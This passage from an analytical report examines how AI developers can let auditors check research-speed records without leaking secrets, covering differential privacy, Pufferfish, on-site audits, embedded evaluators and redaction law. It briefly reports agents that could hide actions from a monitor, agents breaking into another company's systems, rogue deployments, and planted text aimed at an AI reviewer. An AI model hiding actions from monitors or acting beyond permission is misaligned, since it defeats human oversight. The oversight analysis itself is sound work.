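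Group privacy, which extends the guarantee to several rows at once, has the same problem. If the guarantee covers one experiment with an epsilon of 1, removing that experiment can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e. Removing all 132 of C's experiments can change it by a factor of up to e^132, or about 10^57, so C has an epsilon of 132 and effectively no protection. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) note in *Attribute Privacy* that group guarantees are meaningful only when the group is small relative to the dataset, and C accounts for two-thirds of the experiments in quarter 2. To bring C's epsilon down to 1, the company would have to use an epsilon of 1/132 for each experiment, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 187.

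### Repeated reports

Each new report weakens the guarantee. Under the basic composition rule given by Dwork and colleagues, the total epsilon of separate releases is at most the sum of their epsilons. Twelve quarterly reports, each with an epsilon of 1, can therefore have a total epsilon of up to 12, and e^12 is about 163,000. This total applies to a research direction or researcher that appears in all twelve reports. An experiment that starts and finishes within one quarter appears in only one report, so its epsilon stays at 1.

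A rival can reduce the noise by averaging repeated reports. If C completed about 132 experiments every quarter for three years, the average of the twelve noisy counts would have an error of about 61, compared with 212 for a single count. The company could keep the total epsilon at 1 by giving each report an epsilon of 1/12, but the noise in each report would then have a standard deviation of about 2,500.

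More recent methods of accounting give a lower total. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called Gaussian differential privacy, which measures protection by how well the best possible statistical test could tell two datasets apart. Its parameter, μ, grows with the square root of the number of equal releases, so twelve reports at a μ of 1 add up to about 3.5. That is still weak protection, because a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time could detect the true case up to 26 per cent of the time after one report and up to 97 per cent after twelve.

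Dwork and colleagues wanted to publish running totals continually, for example from a website where people checked themselves for symptoms of H1N1 flu. If a company published its running total of experiments every day for 1,024 days, one experiment could change all 1,024 totals, so the ordinary Laplace mechanism would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1,450. Dwork and colleagues' counter adds noise to blocks of time of different lengths, and each day's total includes the noise from the blocks that contain that day. This reduces the standard deviation to about 47. Adding noise to each day's count and summing the results would do about as well over this period, but the counter does better over longer ones. *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2010) describes a counter whose error also grows very slowly with the number of releases.

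These counters protect single events. Dwork and colleagues distinguish this from user-level privacy, which hides everything one person does. They prove that no reasonably accurate method can provide user-level privacy for a continually published figure that repeatedly increases by a large amount. In research records, a research direction takes the place of the user, and a busy direction probably changes a company's totals in this way.

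### Choosing which fact to hide

Differential privacy is meant to let readers learn facts about a whole dataset, and Zhang and colleagues warn that trade secrets can leak even when a company uses it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, explain why with the example of an average. The noise that differential privacy adds is centred on zero, so the average of the noisy data is still an unbiased estimate of the true average. Their examples of business secrets include the mix of server types in a cloud provider's cluster log. Google had similar worries about its own cluster log in 2011.

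Kifer and Machanavajjhala developed Pufferfish privacy, a framework in which the data's owner chooses what to hide. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out, the owner specifies the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that readers should be unable to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions. Each distribution represents what an adversary might believe about the data. For every pair and every distribution, the guarantee is:

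Pr[result | secret 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result | secret 2]

For the invented company, one pair might be "C works" and "C fails". With an epsilon of 1, the published figures could multiply a rival's odds that C works by at most 2.7, which would raise its estimate from 20 per cent to about 40 per cent. The unprotected staffing figures raised it to 67 per cent.

The Wasserstein mechanism, a general method for adding noise under Pufferfish, uses the probability distribution of the published figure under each secret. It sets the scale of the noise by the furthest that any probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the company wants to publish its total for quarter 2 without revealing whether staff moved from B to C. If nobody had moved, the 10 per cent speed-up would have given 154 experiments instead of 198. If the rival believes that these are the only two possible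 totals, the distance is 44 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 62.

That is much less than 212 but still more than the whole increase of 58 experiments since quarter 1. The calculation also depends on what the rival considers possible. If the rival thinks the company may have moved everyone to C, the total could be as high as 330. The distance is then 176 and the standard deviation is about 249, which is worse than making the direction the privacy unit.

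A company does not need to add noise to a figure that is unrelated to the secret. In the invented records, each direction becomes 10 per cent faster whether or not anyone moves, so the company could publish that percentage alone without revealing the move. But publishing it with the exact totals would reveal the move, as the earlier differencing example showed.

Two announcements that are each perfectly safe under Pufferfish can together reveal a secret. Suppose a rival thinks B and C are each equally likely, independently, to have gained or lost staff. The company announces in one report that B and C moved in opposite directions, and in another that B lost staff. Neither announcement alone changes the odds for C, but together they show that C gained staff. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) examines how such guarantees combine.

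Pufferfish can express almost any secret, and differential privacy is a special case of it. *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) applies Pufferfish to an organisation's internal communications, and notes that a specialist in a field can define the secrets without being an expert in privacy. But *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) points out that it can be difficult to find a method that meets the definition.

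### Attribute privacy

Zhang and colleagues use Pufferfish to protect properties of a whole dataset. They distinguish between a property of the particular records, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, and a property of the process that produced them, such as how common the disease is in the population. A research company might want to hide both the share of last quarter's experiments that went to C and the strategy behind it, which will also shape next quarter's experiments.

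For the first kind, Zhang and colleagues propose adding noise from a normal distribution with variance:

σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − V

Here Δ is the most the secret can change the expected value of the published figure, and V is how much the figure varies when the secret stays the same. The constant c depends on δ, a small allowance for cases where the main guarantee fails. If the result is zero or less, the figure needs no added noise, because its natural variation already hides the secret. In their example, a school wants to publish its students' average weight without revealing their average test score. The more closely weight and test scores are related, the more noise the school has to add.

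A smaller example shows why the adversary's prior knowledge matters. Four people each have two yes-or-no attributes. The analyst wants to publish the number of people with the first attribute while hiding the number with the second. The amount of noise needed depends on how strongly the second attribute could affect the chance of having the first.

| Chance of having the first attribute, whatever the second | Scale of the noise | Standard deviation at ε = 1 |
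|---|---|---|
| Between 40% and 60% | 1/ε | 1.4 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 2/ε | 2.8 |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 4/ε | 5.7 |

Group differential privacy would also need a scale of 4/ε. Attribute privacy therefore needs less noise than group differential privacy only if the analyst can rule out a strong relationship between the two attributes. An AI company would have trouble doing that, because the total number of experiments depends so much on which research directions the staff work on. Even the smallest noise in the table is large for a count that can't exceed 4.

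The method for the second kind of property also requires the analyst to know how all the attributes depend on each other. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) proposes a related framework that needs this knowledge only for the sensitive properties. A company using it would still have to guess what its rivals believe about its most valuable research directions.

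### Summary statistic privacy

Lin and colleagues measure privacy by the chance that the best-informed attacker can guess a secret statistic to within a chosen tolerance. They measure damage to the data by the worst-case distance between the released distribution and the true one. To hide an average without adding random noise, they divide the range of possible averages into bins and shift every entry by the same amount, so that the released average is at the middle of its bin.

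Suppose a company wants to release a job log without revealing the average number of GPU-hours per job. A rival considers every average from 0 to 400 equally likely. The company divides this range into bins of 100 and shifts every entry by the same amount, so that the released average is the midpoint of the bin containing the true average. If the true average is 130, the company adds 20 to every entry and the released average is 150. The rival learns only that the true average is between 100 and 200, so its chance of guessing it to within 10 is at most 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent without the log. This method never changes an entry by more than 50 GPU-hours.

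Lin and colleagues prove that for an average, this method causes less than twice the smallest distortion possible at the same level of privacy. They assume that the attacker knows the method, the general shape of the data and the range of possible averages. In the simplest case, the attacker also considers every average in the range equally likely. If a former employee has told the rival that the average is between 125 and 135, the bins hide almost nothing.

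They also tested their methods on real data, including the daily views of 117,277 Wikipedia pages, where they hid the average. They report a better balance between privacy and distortion than with three alternatives, including one based on differential privacy and one based on attribute privacy. But they caution that a fair comparison is difficult because the methods offer different privacy guarantees.

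The method's main weakness for research records is that it protects only the statistic the company chose. Suppose C's log contains five runs that used 10, 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 GPU-hours. The shift changes these figures to 30, 60, 180, 660 and 2,580, but a rival would still recognise the runs as a test of C at scale. To use any of these methods, a company has to list its secrets in advance, including those it doesn't realise a rival could infer.

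### What business statistics suggest

Government statisticians have a similar problem, because a few large companies dominate many business statistics. Webb and colleagues studied the US Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 10 million workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics currently protects it by withholding about 60 per cent of roughly 3.6 million figures. A reader might still be able to recover hidden figures by combining the bureau's tables with those that individual states publish.

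Ordinary differential privacy doesn't suit these data either. Webb and colleagues use the example of Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees in Orange County, California. The noise needed to hide one employee is far too little to protect Disneyland's own employment figure, but enough noise to hide the whole resort would make the county's statistics meaningless. C has the same effect on the invented company's total.

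Earlier proposals gave large workplaces weaker protection than small ones, which Webb and colleagues think would be hard to justify as public policy. They also point out that everyone already knows the large workplaces exist. Their own method puts an interval around each true value and makes the values inside it hard to tell apart, but doesn't try to hide whether a workplace is in the data. The intervals for large workplaces are wider in absolute terms but narrower as a percentage of the true value.

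They recommend basing the intervals on square roots. For example, if two values count as close when their square roots differ by at most 1, the interval around C's 132 experiments runs from about 110 to 156, while the interval around B's 11 runs from about 5 to 19. These intervals would make it harder for a rival to learn C's exact output. But C's 60 experiments in quarter 1 are far below its quarter 2 interval, so the rival could probably still tell that C had grown.

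Statisticians have also adapted Pufferfish to US Census Bureau data that link employers with their employees. At an epsilon of 1 or more, the error was comparable to that of existing methods and sometimes smaller, although some complex tables came out worse. An AI company would have to write its own list of facts to protect, whereas those statisticians could take theirs from the law.

### Where ordinary differential privacy fits

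Differential privacy works well when the secret belongs to one contributor among many, as in a staff survey. A researcher who thinks AI could do their job may not want managers to know, and is more likely to answer honestly if the published result would be nearly the same without their response. Dwork and colleagues designed the guarantee for this purpose, and note that higher participation makes the results more accurate.

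The table gives the noise added to an average of figures between 0 and 100 per cent when epsilon is 1 and the number of contributors is known. It applies to the share of researchers who answer yes to a question and to an average across teams or companies.

| Contributors | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28 percentage points |
| 8 | 18 percentage points |
| 100 | 1.4 percentage points |
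| 800 | 0.2 percentage points |

The noise added by differential privacy would make a survey of the invented company's eight researchers nearly useless, but a survey of 800 would lose almost no accuracy. The same is true of time records. If the company counts at most 60 hours a week for each person, the noise in the average working week of 800 researchers has a standard deviation of about six minutes. Publishing a new average every week would quickly weaken the privacy guarantee, so the company should publish one average for each quarter.

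Pooling AI developers' figures is harder because few companies are at the frontier. With five contributors, noise of 28 percentage points would make it impossible to tell whether AI leads 10 per cent of their research or 40 per cent. An average across 100 companies would be accurate but reveal little about the few whose progress matters most.

A large company might have enough research directions to publish a reasonably accurate total of its experiments while hiding how much each direction contributed. If the noise had a standard deviation of 212 experiments, the total would need to be about 4,200 to keep that to 5 per cent. The company would reach this total with about 86 directions of the average size in the invented records, provided none had more than 150 experiments. It still could not publish a separate figure for each direction.

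## What does on-site-only analysis protect, and what still gets out?

In on-site-only analysis, an auditor works on the full records inside the company's premises or computer systems, and only checked results leave. The auditor sees exact figures, so the company doesn't have to add noise that would swamp a small total. Working in a locked room with no internet connection also makes it hard to copy a job log with a million rows. But the auditor leaves with whatever they remember, which could easily include a short fact like "C's staff doubled".

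### The procedure

An audit of research productivity records might go like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a question, such as how much faster experiments have become. The company checks the auditor's background, and the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement.
2. The company sets up a secure room, or an account on its own systems, from which the auditor can't send or copy files.
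3. The company loads a read-only copy of the records and replaces project names with codes.
4. The auditor writes and runs the analysis there.
5. Someone else does the output check, reviewing the results for hidden secrets.
6. The auditor leaves with a few approved numbers and no other written material.

Suppose an auditor does this with the invented records. To compare the two quarters, they need direction C to have the same code in both. The company can issue new codes for the next audit, but if that audit also covers quarter 2, the auditor will recognise C because it is the only direction with 132 completed experiments.

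The auditor finds that every direction completed 10 per cent more experiments per researcher-week, and asks to release that figure. A rival could learn nothing about C from the figure alone, but could combine it with published totals to calculate C's staffing, as in the earlier differencing example. The checker might release only a range, "between 5 and 15 per cent", but the rival could still calculate that C used 36 to 44 researcher-weeks in quarter 2, about double the 20 in quarter 1. The checker may therefore have to withhold a figure that looks harmless.

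### Three forms of access

| Form | What the auditor sees | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor in a secure room | Records the company has loaded, for days or weeks | No files leave unchecked | The visitor remembers things, and sees only what the company provides |
| Remote execution | Only the results of code they send in | No outsider reads the entries | The auditor can't spot odd entries |
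| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and conversations, often for months | Legal agreements and off-limits subjects | The evaluator learns the most, sometimes by accident |

The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research tried something close to the first form at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", as CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. The restrictions evidently allowed a useful audit, although the researchers were looking for security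 flaws and did not try to measure research speed.

The same two organisations also investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An auditor could look for gaps in productivity records by comparing the records with the payroll. If the invented company left C out of the quarter 2 records, about three of its eight staff would have no recorded work.

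In remote execution, the company gives the auditor a list of the columns and some fake entries for testing. The auditor writes a program, the company runs it on the real records, and a checker reviews the result. The auditor sees much less that they could later remember, but can more easily misread the data. For example, a program that counted every completed job on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Kalos cluster as an experiment would mostly have counted evaluations. An auditor who could read a few dozen entries would probably have noticed this.

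### Evaluators among the staff

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its first such team on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

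Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough. Otherwise, it encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

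A ban on one subject, such as architecture, would be awkward to apply to productivity records. A job log mixes architecture experiments with all the others, so someone at Anthropic would have to remove the architecture jobs before the auditor saw the log. The auditor could then estimate how much compute those jobs used by subtracting the remaining jobs' compute from the cluster's total, but could not tell whether architecture research had become faster.

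Anthropic gives newer partners less access until they have shown they can keep a secret. It plans three tiers, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations. Publication rights also differ by tier.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations will see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property,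 but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls well short of Altman's pledge, partly because the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages. That restriction would matter a lot in an audit of research speed. Anthropic built its automation index partly from Slack messages, so an auditor without access to them could not have checked it properly.

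None of the four assessments at OpenAI is about research speed. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR has come closer to this subject at Anthropic, where it reviewed the company's claims about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A careful reader can find such faults in a written report, but needs the underlying records to calculate a better figure.

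### What people remember and repeat

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how attackers might obtain algorithmic secrets. The experts rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability. These ratings are judgements, not counts of actual leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out employees who let something slip in casual conversation, at a conference or at a social event. An auditor can make the same slips, and METR has designed many of its rules to prevent them.

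METR published an outline of those rules in February 2026. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and starts the names of documents and chat channels with the level. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is, and call the developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's answers, and they keep their code for the evaluation in a separate, secret copy.

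New METR staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and reviews what went wrong. Its list of easy mistakes includes revealing meeting names on the display outside a room, and betting on public prediction markets about subjects staff may have inside knowledge of. METR also warns against sweeping remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". A listener who knows that METR has seen several unreleased models could learn something about all of them from that remark.

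The auditor's own computers are another target. METR's *Updates* says that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If an auditor takes away only approved numbers, a breach of its computers should expose much less than if it keeps a copy of the records.

These measures can't make people forget what they saw. A former auditor who joins a rival could steer its researchers away from an idea that failed at the audited company, without copying a file or naming a source, and might not even notice doing so. The audited company would struggle to prove this, because the only visible result would be that the rival never ran a particular experiment.

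A waiting period between jobs would reduce the damage. Suppose an evaluator spends four months at one company, learns secrets at a steady rate and starts at a rival the next day. Suppose also that secrets lose half their value every four months. Those learned on the first day will have lost half their value by the time the evaluator changes jobs, while those learned on the last day will have lost almost none, so on average the secrets keep about 72 per cent. After a year's wait, the average falls to 9 per cent. But few people with the right skills would accept a year away from the industry unless somebody paid them.

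### One auditor, several rivals

The problem is more immediate when an auditor works for rivals at the same time. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access. METR now has a team inside Anthropic and an agreement for an assessment at OpenAI. According to Clubic, the Anthropic team does not share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The Indian Express reported that the AI companies have discussed stricter measures with evaluators, such as having company staff watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

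A ban on working for rival companies at the same time is easier to apply to individual auditors than to their organisation. METR can send different staff to each company, but its managers must still plan the work, review drafts and answer questions from both teams. An honest auditor can also leak information through their questions. If an auditor who has just seen a rival's log asks the invented company why it has no experiments on model compression, the company may guess that another company's experiments on it are going well.

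Experience at several companies is valuable for the same reason. An auditor who has seen three companies' logs can tell whether a 10 per cent speed-up is unusual and whether one company counts its experiments oddly, both of which would be hard to judge from a single company's log.

### The conflict with compartmentalisation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, a defence that divides information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole of a secret. The divisions become stricter at each security level from the second to the fifth. At the top two levels, a company might also use isolated facilities and restrict its researchers' travel and communication.

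An auditor who checks research speed needs the opposite. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants employee-level access to all relevant data, logs and documentation, even where a developer might try to hide something unfavourable. With that access, an auditor could know more about a company's research directions than almost any of its employees.

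The better a company compartmentalises its research, the larger the share of its leakage risk that comes from a single auditor with full access. Suppose each of the invented company's eight employees knows about only one direction and has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it. The expected loss is 8 × 0.01 × 1, or 0.08 directions. An auditor who knows about all four directions and is just as likely to leak adds 0.04, which raises the expected loss by half. If every employee also knew about all four, the expected loss from staff would be 0.32, and the auditor would raise it by only an eighth.

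The company could use four auditors and show each one a single research direction, so that one leak would expose only one direction. But no auditor could then check that the working hours added up to the payroll, or that the company had not moved slow experiments into a direction someone else was auditing.

A compromise is to let one auditor see the coded totals for every direction and read the details of only a few, chosen at random after the company has handed over its records. Suppose a company has 40 directions and has falsified the records of four. If the auditor reads eight in detail and can always recognise a false record, the chance of catching at least one is:

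1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

With 16 directions, the chance rises to 88 per cent. The auditor never learns what most of the directions are about, but can still see from the coded totals which ones have grown.

Fear of leaks can also make a company's staff less willing to help. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could discourage others from talking to the evaluators.

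### Harmless questions and telling refusals

Output checks usually look at one result at a time, but several results that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Suppose a company has 64 research directions and exactly one has doubled its staff. The checker allows any count that covers at least ten directions. The auditor numbers the directions from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary. For each digit position, the auditor asks how many of the directions with a 1 in that position have doubled their staff. Each count covers 32 directions, so the checker allows it. The six answers, each 0 or 1, together give the binary number of the direction that grew.

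A dishonest auditor can also hide information inside a legitimate result. A program might report a speed-up of 10.03 per cent when the true figure is 10.00, with the last digit standing for the third direction. Rounding to a whole number removes this message, but the auditor could find other ways to hide one. The company can limit these leaks by approving the full list of questions before the auditor sees any records, and by checking all the results together at the end.

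Refusing to answer a question can give away information too. METR warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". If a METR employee told a journalist that they had no access to three developers' unreleased models but declined to comment on a fourth developer's, the journalist could guess that they had access to the fourth's. METR therefore gives staff standard responses to sensitive questions.

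An output checker can make the same mistake. Suppose the checker refuses to release figures for 90 per cent of the directions that work and 10 per cent of those that fail, because successes are worth more to a rival. If one direction in five works, a refusal raises the chance that C works from 20 to 69 per cent:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

That is slightly more than a rival would have learned from seeing that C's staff had doubled. A rule that doesn't depend on the content, such as refusing every figure for a single direction, would avoid this.

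### Secure enclaves and AI reviewers

Remote execution requires the auditor to trust that the company ran the program unchanged, and the company to trust that the program doesn't secretly send out records. A secure enclave can help with both. This protected part of a computer keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter them. The hardware also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running. The company can inspect the program in advance, and the auditor can use the attestation to confirm that the same program produced the result.

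An enclave doesn't show that the records are true, since it would also calculate an accurate average from false timesheets. It doesn't replace the output check, because the six questions about 64 directions would work just as well on data inside an enclave. The basic technology is mature, and cloud providers already rent out machines with enclaves, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to break it. Some of these attacks need physical access to the machine, and a company being audited has a motive to fake a good result, so the machine should probably belong to somebody else.

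An AI model could replace the human auditor inside the enclave. It would read the job log, staff messages and agents' reasoning, answer an agreed question such as "By what percentage did research speed up?", and then lose all memory of what it had read. This would largely solve the problem that a human auditor remembers what they read and might later work for a rival, so a company could let the model read Slack messages that it would never show to such a person.

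Using an AI model as the reviewer is a much less mature idea than the enclaves it would run in. The model would need to judge research as well as a human expert and ignore any text in the records written to influence its answer. The two sides would also have to agree on which model to use, since an auditor may not trust the company's own model, and the company may not want to give its records to a competitor's model.

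Erasing the reviewer's memory also makes its answer harder to check, because nobody can ask it later why it rejected a figure, as they could with a human auditor. The company could keep a sealed copy of the records and run the same model on them again if someone disputed the result. A second run would show whether the first had followed the agreed procedure, but if the model had misunderstood the records, it would probably misunderstand them again.

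## Who decides what is withheld?

The developer usually decides what to withhold. It knows best which figures would help a rival, but it also gains if embarrassing figures stay private. A reader who sees that a table is missing can't tell whether the developer withheld it to protect secrets, to avoid embarrassment, or for both reasons.

Suppose the company in the invented records announces its 41 per cent rise in experiments per researcher-week but withholds the breakdown by research direction as a trade secret. The breakdown would indeed reveal the growth of direction C, but it would also show that each direction became only 10 per cent faster.

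Companies can also choose which measures to publish after seeing the results. For example, outsiders can't know whether OpenAI would have mentioned experiments per active experimenter if the number had fallen instead of reaching a record. Whether a result is bad news also depends on the audience. A company that fears regulation has a reason to understate automation, while one that is raising money may want its AI tools to appear to speed up research a lot.

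### How real secrets give cover

Suppose a developer has 100 figures that outsiders would like to see. Twenty are bad news, and 30 per cent of both the good and the bad figures contain real secrets. An honest developer withholds only the 30 secret figures, of which 6 are bad news. A dishonest one also withholds the other 14 bad figures, for a total of 44. Bad news then makes up 45 per cent of the withheld figures, compared with 20 per cent for the honest developer. A reader who sees one gap in a report can't easily tell which kind of developer wrote it.

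If only 5 of the 100 figures contained real secrets, the honest developer would withhold 5 and the dishonest one 24, including 20 that were bad news. The dishonest developer would find it hard to explain why it withheld nearly five times as many. Secrecy is therefore a better pretext for a company that has many real secrets, and an AI developer's research records contain many.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They want independent auditors to see that information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal. Fist and colleagues, in a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US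 think tank, likewise argue that judging claims about automated research takes more than open letters and private studies from AI companies.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and METR and the companies split control over publication. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and about trends in the pace of progress.

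Each company decided which of its non-public facts could go from METR's private report into the public one. It could ask METR to remove a fact, or to publish it without the company's name. But no company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

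The public report opens with a redaction statement, which says that none of the companies withheld anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

METR acknowledges that this arrangement "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and the report doesn't show where they were removed.

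METR also needs good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented under the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

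Letting companies withdraw without being named could have biased the whole report. If a fifth company had taken part and left after reading a damaging private report, the public would have seen the same four names and a more favorable picture of the industry. There is no evidence that this happened, but the rules would have concealed it. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, although some companies might then refuse to join.

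The redaction statement is also limited to METR's conclusions about rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. If one company had removed a figure showing that its research had doubled in speed, METR could still have truthfully issued the same statement, as long as the figure did not affect those conclusions. Readers who want to know about research speed need an auditor's statement that covers it.

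### What trade secret law protects

Companies often say they withhold information because it is a trade secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

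Showing a job log to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement should normally preserve this protection, because the law requires only reasonable measures to keep a secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a pesticide maker had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it.

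Negative results can qualify as trade secrets. Most US states have adopted versions of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the Act's official commentary gives the example of long and expensive research which proves that a process will not work. The invented company could therefore claim protection for the knowledge that direction B failed, provided it had kept that knowledge secret.

Trade secret law does little to stop rivals from inferring a secret from published data. It prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy, but it allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. If the company publishes its staffing table and a rival works out from it that C is succeeding, the rival has probably done nothing unlawful, so the company has to protect the secret before it publishes.

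Courts do not routinely check a company's redactions either. They consider whether a missing figure was correctly labelled a "trade secret" only if somebody brings a case. The federal act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who believed a redaction hid illegal conduct could use this protection, but a misleading speed-up figure may not be illegal.

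### Redaction under state law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows developers of the largest AI models to redact the safety documents it requires them to publish. A redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

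In the American University Business Law Review, Andrea Martinez (2025) finds these grounds unclear when a document contains someone else's secrets. Martinez notes that the trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets, so a developer with another company's confidential information might have to argue that a different law requires the redaction. A job log could raise this problem if it revealed the design of a supplier's unreleased chip.

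In July 2026 Illinois adopted a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It copies California's redaction rules and also requires an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The table shows who can see what from a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million.

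| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety documents, with redactions | Safety documents and the audit report, with redactions |
| State officials | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use of AI | The same summaries, and the redacted audit report |
| Auditor | No audit required | All material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| How long the developer keeps the unredacted versions | Five years | Five years; for the audit report, as long as a model is in use plus five years |
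| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |

The Illinois auditor can read the redacted material, although the developer may require on-site review and forbid copying or note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction rules, so an auditor who compares the redacted and unredacted versions of a document and finds an unnecessary redaction could presumably report a violation. But the developer redacts the audit report before the public or the state receives it. Only the attorney general can sue, and would have to challenge a redaction without having read the redacted text. A fine of $1 million would also hardly deter a company that spends billions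 of dollars a year on compute.

Neither law requires figures on research speed. Both concern catastrophic risks, such as the risk that an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must describe how they manage such risks from using their own models internally, and send summaries of their assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries might include data on automated research, but only if the developer considers it relevant.

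Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that redacted its records to make a dangerous acceleration look harmless might break this rule. One that only exaggerated its speed-up to impress investors probably would not, although it could violate securities law.

### What happens to records in government hands

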